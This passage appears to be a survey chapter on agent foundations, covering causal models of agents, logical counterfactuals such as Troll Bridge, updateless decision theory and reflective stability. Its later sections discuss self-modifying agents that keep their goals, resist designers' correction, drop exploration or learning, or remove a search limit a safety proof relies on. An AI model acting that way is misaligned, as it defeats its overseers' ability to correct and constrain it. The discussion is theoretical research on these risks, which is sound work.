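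2. A similar experiment without the drug gives, say, a probability of 0.3. Since the experimenter set X in both cases, the difference between 0.8 and 0.3 is an effect of the drug.
3. Mixing ordinary conditions with an intervention on Y gives the ordinary probability of form 1, say 0.6. If a fraction r of patients normally take the drug, then 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.6, so r = 0.6.

So the doctor's choices reveal the whole model of X and Y. A doctor with regret of up to 0.05 may change treatment slightly early or late, so the first estimate could be anywhere between about 0.76 and 0.84.

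Richens and Everitt prove that the causal model can be recovered from the agent's policy in almost all environments that meet their assumptions. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. With zero regret, the policy determines the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility. With a small regret δ, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

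The theorem implies a limit on what an agent can learn from passive data. If the agent has only the joint distribution of two correlated variables X and Y, the causal models X → Y and Y → X may fit it equally well. An agent that cannot tell them apart cannot respond well to every intervention, however much of the same data it receives.

Few real systems are likely to fully satisfy the assumption about interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model. Their theorem also excludes decisions that change the environment on which utility depends, so it covers diagnosis, for example, but not a robot that moves objects. They expect the result to extend to such decisions. The 2025 theorem on general agents covers sequences of actions but recovers only transition probabilities between fully observed states. Richens and colleagues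 suggest that adapting to changed environments and adapting to new goals require different degrees of causal knowledge.

Levine points out that the recovery procedure needs unlimited, exact access to the policy. No one has yet shown how many sampled actions would be enough. He also notes that the theorem does not establish whether the agent represents the model internally. Richens and Everitt cite a relevant experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

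Song and Cai tested agents built from language models on tasks such as tool use. Their method, Causal Compose, records how one module responds to actions in another and uses the resulting causal graph to predict the effects of new actions. They report that this improved planning, most clearly in structured tool-use environments. The experiments show that causal structure can help such agents, but they do not test whether capable agents acquire it themselves, because the method supplies the graph.

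Their guarantee for the graph is also one-sided, because it covers missed links but not false ones. The method keeps a link after a single confirmed response. If there are ten true links and each trial detects the link it tests with probability at least 0.4, then 14 trials per link are enough to find all ten with 95% probability. A hidden common cause could still produce a false link if it affects both the agent's choice of action and the response.

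### The choice of variables

All these results start from a chosen list of variables, and one can object that this choice determines what counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a thermometer's label depends on which other variables are in the model. A blueprint (B) determines the thermometer (T), which determines whether the reading is correct (C). With all three variables included, their procedure labels B a decision, C a utility and T neither. T becomes a decision if B is left out, and a utility if C is left out instead.

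They accept that the labels depend on the chosen variables, but argue that each label is reasonable. A model without the blueprint still reflects that somebody chose to make this kind of thermometer so that it would read correctly. The mechanism variable for T describes how the thermometer depends on the blueprint if the model includes the blueprint, and which thermometers get made if it doesn't. Once the variables are fixed, experiments determine the labels, so modellers cannot choose them freely.

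This reply makes the definition coherent, but the choice of model can still change a safety verdict. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to control the environment. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in the detailed model, so the single-agent incentive test does not apply. In a coarser model with one agent, the test finds an incentive to control both the environment's state and the reward.

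Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include what they care about, and to know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. The variables should also be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. The outputs of two copies of A() violate this condition, just as they violate STIT's independence assumption.

### Time order from factorisations

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts from a finite set of possible outcomes rather than a list of variables chosen in advance. Any way of dividing the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, for which each combination of values corresponds to exactly one outcome. For example, suit and rank form a factorisation of a pack of 52 cards.

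The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of a card's colour contains only suit, while the history of "this card is a red ace" contains suit and rank. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so colour comes before "red ace". If we think of the factors as independent random choices, a later variable depends on all the choices that an earlier one does, plus at least one more. If two variables' histories share no factors, the variables are independent whenever the factors are.

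Defining new variables can reveal a time order in data. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.7, and Y copies X with errors 10% of the time. An observer who knows only their joint distribution sees that X and Y are correlated, which fits a causal arrow in either direction. The observer can then define a variable Z, which is 1 when X and Y differ. The probability that Z = 1 is 0.1 whatever X is, but about 0.05 when Y = 1 and about 0.21 when Y = 0, so Z is independent of X but not of Y.

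Assume X and Z are independent because their histories have no factor in common. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or Z. None is in Z's history, so all are in Y's. By the same reasoning, Z's history is contained in Y's. Since Z varies, its history contains at least one factor, which is in Y's history but not in X's. Therefore X comes before Y. The argument holds for every factorisation that fits the data, including those with hidden factors, and does not require assuming a graph.

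Pearl's methods would also draw an arrow from X to Y if given Z as a third variable. Garrabrant's framework includes Z automatically, because Z is a function of X and Y. It can also handle all three together, even though they are not logically independent.

The method assumes that exact independences reflect the underlying structure, but some are coincidences. If X is 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7, then Y is independent of Z too. Z's history would then have to be contained in Y's and also share nothing with it, which is impossible unless Z is constant. No factorisation fits, so the observer learns nothing about the time order. The framework also doesn't identify decisions or utilities, so even a known time order doesn't show which variables belong to an agent.

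## Logical counterfactuals

An agent choosing between two actions has to compare what would happen if it took each. This is a problem for a deterministic program, because its output is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. If the program A() returns 5, then "A() returns 10" contradicts arithmetic just as "2 + 2 = 5" does. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if such a fact were different. An agent that understands its own code needs some way to determine which of these claims to act on.

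Conditional probability does not supply logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent is certain it won't return 10, it gives that action probability 0, so the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0.

An intervention such as do(A = 10) avoids the division by zero because it sets A directly, but it changes only that one variable. If two copies of A() play the prisoner's dilemma, intervening on the first leaves the second unchanged, so the agent considers outcomes in which the copies act differently, which is mathematically impossible. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would give the best result. Supposing a different output changes what every machine that implements the function does, but it is explicitly a supposition about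 mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss formalising such suppositions with graphical models and with proof search. Löb's theorem bears directly on the proof-search approach.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is again Demski and Garrabrant's program U(), which returns whatever A() returns. Their agent looks for a proof before it chooses:

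```
A():
    search for PA proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though the $5 is worth less and its default is to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

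1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The search then finds a proof with x > y, so A() returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The antecedent "A() = 10" is false, which makes the second half true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this argument from the source code, so PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, although every step is valid and P is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "A() = 10 → U() = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10, when the conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5. More thinking does not correct this mistake, because the proof itself contains no error.

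Simplifying P helps explain the result. In this universe U() always equals A(), so the first half of P is always true and the second half means that A() is not 10. P is therefore equivalent to "A() = 5", and the agent returns 5 exactly when it can prove that it returns 5, which is Henkin's equation p ↔ □p again.

The agent's default of 10 matters to the proof, so Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent with no default. It looks for short proofs first and takes whichever action they show to be better. In this problem it takes the $10, because it can work out the right values directly from U(). But if someone replaces U() with an equivalent program that is hard to analyse, the direct proofs get longer while the spurious proof stays almost the same length, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

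### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that researchers call the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Suppose the new agent found a proof that A() = 10 → U() = 0. From the code of U(), PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, so it proves that A() is not 10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, PA could prove this too, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no such spurious proof exists. If PA is sound, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take an action, so the rule is never triggered.

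Proof-based decision theory, the method introduced with U(), gets the same protection without a separate rule. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. In the 5-and-10 problem, it proves that taking the $10 yields 10. It may also prove that taking the $10 yields 0, but this doesn't affect its choice because it uses the higher figure. A spurious proof can't make it take the $5 either. If PA is sound, the theorem about the action the agent actually takes is true, so the agent receives the amount it proved, which is at least $10. The chicken rule is still implicit, because a proof that the agent won't take an action yields proofs that the action leads to every possible utility, including the highest.

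Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do does not solve these problems. Some uncertainty is realistic, since no real machine's hardware is perfectly reliable. It makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but it does not make them sensible. An agent that nearly always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would go on to do other disastrous things. That would be a bad reason to keep turning left.

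Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random gives it real evidence about what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action on purpose. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent with a settled policy of stealing.

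### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, turns the repair against the agent. The agent can cross a river by a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent: return −10
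    if the agent crosses and PA is consistent:   return 10
    if the agent does not cross:                 return 0
```

Let c be the sentence "the agent crosses". With these payoffs, a proof-based agent that considers crossing first will cross exactly when PA proves c → U() = 10. Now reason inside PA:

1. Suppose PA proves c → U() = −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, it crosses only if PA proves c → U() = 10.
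4. U() cannot be both 10 and −10, so from lines 1 and 3, PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. The search in line 3 succeeded, and PA can verify that it did. Success makes the agent cross, so PA also proves that it crosses.
6. From lines 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
8. Dropping the supposition in line 2, we get c → U() = −10, on the supposition in line 1.

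PA has now proved that if c → U() = −10 is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves c → U() = −10. The agent also proves that not crossing yields 0, so if PA is consistent, the agent wades.

*Troll Bridge* makes the suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general, because "if A, then □B → B" does not imply "if A, then B". Putting the supposition about provability first avoids this problem.

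### Whether refusing is a mistake

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He accepts its decision to stay off the bridge, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove PA's consistency. But he thinks it should be unsure what would have happened, and should not reason as if its choice of route could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares it to a chess player who sees that endangering the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move after reasoning that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

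One commenter defended the agent with a shorter version of its reasoning. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its logic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Another commenter pointed out that an observer who knew the agent's code should draw the same conclusion on seeing it cross. Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to expect more bad moves after a bad-looking one, but he still rejects the inference when the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it.

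The defence is harder to maintain for an agent that can weigh risks. In the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge*, the agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, which is the chicken rule again, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

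Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses. It cannot have crossed to maximize expected utility, because staying yields 0. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove unconditionally that crossing yields −10, so it refuses to cross. This argument depends almost not at all on the size of the loss. If an explosion yielded only −0.000001, and the agent began 99% confident that the bridge would hold, crossing would seem to be worth about 9.9, and the agent would still refuse. A cautious agent would have taken that bet, so the refusal looks like an error here.

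Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. There, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking anyway, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A proof-based agent likewise treats its action as an observation and considers what that would reveal about itself.

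Changing the agent's details doesn't help much. If the agent crosses by default or in a tie, we can change the troll to punish crossings made for that reason. If it explores at random, the troll can punish exploration. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor facing a series of such bridges may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian argument and never cross again. A learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

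Demski prefers to let an agent learn its counterfactual expectations from experience, even when they conflict with what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges could then expect to cross this one safely. He calls this a sacrifice, but says that something like it seems necessary, because an agent whose expectations always follow provable implication would again refuse to cross. A critic suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the dangerous proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, while useful beliefs take time to form, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss the proof would also act on poor beliefs.

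### Provable implication and modal fixed points

The agents above all read "if I did φ, ψ would happen" as "PA proves φ → ψ". This reading satisfies two of the axioms for causal interventions. Effectiveness holds because PA proves φ → φ, and composition holds because adding a provable consequence of φ to φ doesn't change what φ provably implies. But the reading violates uniqueness. If PA refutes φ, then φ provably implies every outcome. If PA does not refute φ, then φ may not provably imply any particular outcome.

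Provability logic makes it possible to compute what these agents do without searching for proofs. Let f mean that the original agent takes the $5, t that the proof-based agent takes the $10 in the same universe, and c that the proof-based agent crosses the bridge. Assume that the searches are unlimited and that ties go to the $10 and to crossing. The programs then give the equations

- f ↔ □f
- t ↔ □(t → t)
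- c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥).

As with PrudentBot, we can evaluate them on a chain of worlds, where □A is true in a world if A is true in all lower-numbered worlds.

| World | □⊥ | f: takes $5 | t: takes $10 | c: crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 and beyond | false | true | true | false |

In world 1, c is false because world 0 contains both a crossing and □⊥. The columns for c and □⊥ match in every world, so PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. "If it crosses, the bridge explodes" therefore accurately describes this agent. The fixed points determine exactly what the agent does and what PA can prove about it, but they leave the meaning of "if" unchanged. They therefore give the same results as proof-based decision theory, whose agent succeeds with the two bills but refuses to cross the bridge.

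With provable implication, an agent doesn't have to locate copies of itself to take them into account. If PA proves that the agent and its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma always return the same output, it also proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even if nothing in the universe's code marks the opponent as a copy.

### The shortest proof

When PA proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ, one might trust the implication with the shorter proof. In the 5-and-10 problem, "taking 10 yields 10" follows from one line of U(), while "taking 10 yields 0" needs an argument about the whole agent. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. The conjecture had to remain informal because nobody had defined "legitimate", so a counterexample has to appeal to intuition.

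Eisenstat supplied one in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It is Troll Bridge without the troll:

```
U():
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent:   return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent: return 0
    otherwise:                         return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise:                         return 2
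```

By the same argument as in the bridge example, PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. It does not prove A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, because in any model of PA where □⊥ holds, every proof search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Only the first implication has a proof, so it counts as a valid counterfactual under the conjecture. But intuitively, if the agent took action 1, PA would still be consistent and the agent would get 10. An account of counterfactuals should at least not treat a payoff of 0 as certain.

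The example also works when both implications are provable. If A() considers only proofs of at most n symbols, the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only like log n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, since a simulation of the agent shows that it takes action 2, which makes the conditional true because its antecedent is false. But this proof must have more than n symbols, or A() would have found it and taken action 1. For large n, the proof of the unintuitive claim that action 1 yields 0 is therefore far shorter.

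Eisenstat attributes the problem to the short proof reasoning from effect to cause. It starts from the agent's action and infers that the proof search must have succeeded, when in fact the search causes the action. An intervention in a causal model blocks that inference by cutting the links between a variable and its causes, but logic has no established equivalent of this cut. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a version based on a measure of distance between statements, but an update to it reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

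No account so far handles all the examples. An agent that intervenes on its output takes the $10 and crosses the bridge, since the intervention does not change whether PA is consistent, but it treats a second copy of itself as independent. An agent that chooses the best provable pair takes the $10 and accounts for copies, but refuses to cross. An agent that uses the shortest proof takes the $10 only if the universe is easy to analyse, and it makes the wrong forecast at the bridge.

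### Counterpossibles

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and they disagree about whether any are false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the orthodox view of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis that all of them are true. On their accounts, "if α were so, β would be so" depends on whether β holds in the relevant possible worlds where α holds. An impossible α holds in no possible world, so no world can make the conditional false. Williamson also argues for the view without appealing to possible worlds. If α could not hold without β, then β would hold if α did. An impossible α could not hold with or without β, so the counterfactual is true for any β.

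The usual objection is that some counterpossibles sound plainly false. Squaring the circle is impossible, yet it seems wrong to say that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in South America at the time would have cared. Williamson attributes such reactions to a fallible rule of thumb for judging conditionals. He points out that "every golden mountain is a valley" also sounds false, although logicians count it as true because there are no golden mountains. He adds that a true counterpossible can still be informative. For example, someone who hears from a reliable source that 2 + 2 would have been 5 if Plato had been Socrates can learn that Plato could not have been Socrates.

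If Williamson is right, an agent cannot rank its actions by asking which logical counterfactuals are true. When A() returns 5, "if A() returned 10, U() would return 10" and "if A() returned 10, U() would return 0" are both true. The agent needs another standard, but using what it can prove leads back to spurious proofs. Williamson's view leaves ordinary counterfactuals about hardware intact, since a machine that runs A() could have malfunctioned. But a malfunction in one machine is no evidence of what its copy would do.

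Another of Williamson's arguments creates a problem for any theory of logical counterfactuals. He says that counterfactuals are about things, not our ways of referring to them, so exchanging two names for the same thing should not change whether a counterfactual is true. If A() returns 5, then "A()" and "5" refer to the same number, and supposing that A() is 10 amounts to supposing that 5 is 10. A useful logical counterfactual has to distinguish these suppositions. Williamson associates sensitivity to the choice of name with statements about evidence or belief. This may suit Demski's proposal, which treats counterfactuals as an agent's learned expectations.

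Some philosophers, including Daniel Nolan, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, think some counterpossibles are false. Brogaard and Salerno add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory. These are sets of sentences that may leave out some of their own logical consequences, and a world is closer to ours if fewer of its sentences conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson objects that counting sentences gives no useful measure when both worlds being compared contain infinitely many conflicting sentences. For functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise calls for nontrivial logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity. In the Troll Bridge problem, a similarity measure would have to determine whether the closest world where the agent crosses is one where the bridge holds or one where PA is inconsistent, since calling the worlds impossible doesn't settle this.

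Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic are valid. Jenny argues that it is true that if an algorithm could do this, one could also decide which programs halt, but false that if an algorithm could do this, one could also decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians can state the same facts without supposing anything impossible, because a machine with an oracle for validity can solve the halting problem but cannot decide arithmetical truth. The machine's definition specifies where it uses the oracle, so it is clear what changes when the oracle's answers change. Demski and Garrabrant observe that decision problems look easy from outside for a similar reason, since whoever writes one down has already specified where the agent fits into the universe, whereas an agent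 inside the universe has to work this out.

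## Reflective stability

An agent that can change its own code has to choose what kind of agent to be, and it may decide to remove a feature its designers were relying on. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can modify itself or build a successor, it will only build successors that think similarly in that regard.

The phrase "in some regard" is needed because an agent might keep its goal but replace its method of planning. Demski and colleagues add that claims about reflective stability only make sense relative to a set of possible modifications. An agent may keep a feature when removing it would mean losing half its memory, but drop it when it can do so with a smaller loss. So an agent is reflectively stable with respect to a feature F and a set M of modifications if it would not choose any modification in M that removes F.

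A weaker property, reflective consistency, requires only that the agent would approve a successor like itself. A satisficer, for example, accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a threshold, say 50. It would approve another satisficer that it expects to achieve 60, so it is reflectively consistent. But it would also approve a maximiser that it expects to achieve 90, so it is not reflectively stable.

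Reflective stability also differs from dynamic consistency, which means that an agent still wants to carry out the plan it preferred earlier when the time comes to act on it. The satisficer could carry out every plan it makes and still approve the maximiser.

Stability does not make an agent good. An agent that cares only about paperclips will normally build only successors that share this goal. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines its title term as a property that has several stable versions, such that an agent with any one of them wants to keep it. A self-improving AI that cannot play poker will probably correct this as it gets smarter, but it has no similar reason to correct a bad goal.

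### Newcomb's problem

Decision rules can also be unstable. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

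A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains.

Suppose the agent learns about the game a day before the predictor examines its code. If it leaves its code unchanged and takes both boxes, it expects $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The rewrite would cause the predictor to find different code, so causal decision theory itself recommends the change.

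Causal decision theory does not recommend becoming an evidential decision theorist, however. Suppose a second predictor examined the agent's code last week and has already filled a second pair of boxes. Nothing the agent does today can affect that prediction, so the agent would design a successor that takes one box in the first game and both boxes in the second. The successor treats predictions differently depending on whether the predictor examined the code before or after the rewrite. An evidential decision theorist takes one box in both games, so neither game gives it a reason to change.

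### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging is a problem for evidential decision theory too. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying just loses $10. Causal and evidential decision theorists both update on the coin and refuse. If they could rewrite themselves before the toss, both would become agents that pay.

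An agent that refuses once the coin has landed heads would have removed its own tendency to refuse if it had had the chance. One can still argue that refusing is right at that point, because the agent will never receive the $100, and the instability does not refute this argument. Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, and they use this as a demanding test of rationality.

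Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game that does not need a perfect predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoffs make it best for him to be honest. Alice loses nothing by showing a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, and her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers ½ and she loses 25 cents. Alice can get this smaller expected loss only if she hides a low card even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

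### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to avoid such reversals. The agent takes the action that looks best from its prior, without updating on what it has observed. Let p be the prior, u the utility and π\* the agent's policy. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a separate action a for each observation o:

π\*(o) = argmax_a E_p[u | π\*(o) = a].

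In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes heads, but UDT takes the expectation over both results of the toss. Paying has an expected value of $45, so the agent pays. Conditioning on π\*(o) = a means supposing that the agent's own program outputs a when given o, so UDT still needs an account of logical counterfactuals.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability 0.2 to pressing green in the other round, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. Red looks better whenever this probability is below one third, so an agent with such a belief in both rounds presses red twice and gets $5 instead of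 $10.

Dai's 2010 correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax_π E_p[u | π\* = π].

UDT 1.1 compares all four combinations of buttons and picks green twice. An agent using UDT 1.0 that expected to press red twice would gain $5 by modifying itself to press green twice. If the experimenter did not tell the agent which round it was in, both choices would be responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would also press green twice.

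An updateless agent can still use evidence. Demski and colleagues change the mugging so that Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega's payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads given the same practice tosses. UDT 1.1 then uses those tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and pays only if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would have done across all possible practice results, and UDT 1.1 ignores the practice tosses and always pays.

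Demski and Garrabrant see a deeper problem with UDT. A UDT agent does what its earlier self would have chosen, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. But an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

### Fair problems

Even UDT 1.1 is not stable in every world. Suppose someone pays $1,000 to every agent that does not use UDT 1.1, regardless of how the agent acts. An agent using UDT 1.1 would then gain by switching to another rule, even one that chooses all the same actions. One can construct a similar world for any decision rule, so no rule is stable in every world where rewards depend on how an agent thinks.

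Demski and colleagues therefore assume that decision problems are fair. A fair problem can punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not for running on a particular kind of processor or being written in C++ instead of Python. Formally, two policies must have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour once all their self-modifications have taken effect.

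Newcomb's problem is fair by the standard that payoffs depend on an agent's behaviour and not on its reasoning. Defenders of causal decision theory often reply that the predictor simply rewards irrational agents, but the predictor responds to which boxes the agent will take, and an agent that takes one box does equally well whatever its reasoning. Counterfactual mugging is also fair by this standard, provided that behaviour includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise. A causal decision theorist can reject the standard and insist that a fair problem reward only the act itself. The dispute is then about whether to judge a decision theory by single acts or by whole policies.

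Some problems discussed earlier are unfair by the same standard. The troll in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge responds to an agent's reason for crossing, and CliqueBot responds to the exact text of its opponent's code. A stability theorem that assumes fairness does not cover an agent that expects to face such problems.

### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will try to keep its goals. The argument has four premises:

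1. The agent judges possible futures by its present utility function.
2. It can predict how a modification would change its later actions.
3. Its utility function does not reward or punish modifications themselves.
4. A successor with a different goal would choose actions that do less well by the present utility function.

It follows that changing the goal has a lower expected utility than keeping it.

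Any of these premises can fail. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the first three and gives examples from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Model-free agents, which learn without a model of the world, violate the first. Off-policy agents such as Q-learners, which learn about one policy while following another, violate the second. A learned reward function may violate the third. The fourth fails if, for example, someone offers a paperclip maximiser a billion paperclips to start collecting stamps instead.

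The second premise also affects whether an agent would want to improve itself. An agent that cannot tell what its successor would want has a reason not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk from a misaligned AI, and to align an improved version. He considers the safer orders much more likely.

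*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument with an agent that can change its utility function or policy at every step. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent gets rewards for making legal moves and for winning, and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose it averages a reward of 0.6 per move, and each later move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing on is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the change, the agent would not care which moves it made and would average, say, 0.05. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

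| Agent | Utility function used | Who it assumes will choose later moves | Keep goal | Change goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present or future policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | present | present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present | future policy | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because its new utility function will give everything the maximum value. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches.

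An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent would modify itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. They assume that neither the utility function nor the world's response depends on modifications, which excludes the stamp collector's bargain. Their theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the agent's observations but not its utility function.

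Preserving the goal can also make other useful features unstable. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its badly specified utility function. If its utility function is designed to change as it learns what people value, the agent will want to become one that no longer learns. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

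### Agents that make small mistakes

The realistic agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose expected discounted utility at the start is within ε of the best possible. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent may therefore adopt changes whose expected loss, measured at step t, is as large as

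min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1 at step 23 and reaches 10, the most an agent can lose, at step 45. This is a worst case, and many such agents would do better. The deterioration also happens only if later versions fall short of the standard the first one met. If the agent's current policy is still within ε of the best in the situation it has reached, that policy can be at most ε worse there than the original one.

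Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser with slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discounting does not get worse over time, because it never makes a change that looks harmful by its own nearly correct standards. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 in utility.

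### A shutdown button the agent does not keep

Safety can depend on features of an AI other than its goals and decision rules. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives the example of an AI whose code runs a program search for exactly 100 iterations. Its designer has proved that a search this short cannot find a malicious program capable of taking over the system. If a longer search gives better results, the AI has a reason to remove the limit that the proof depends on.

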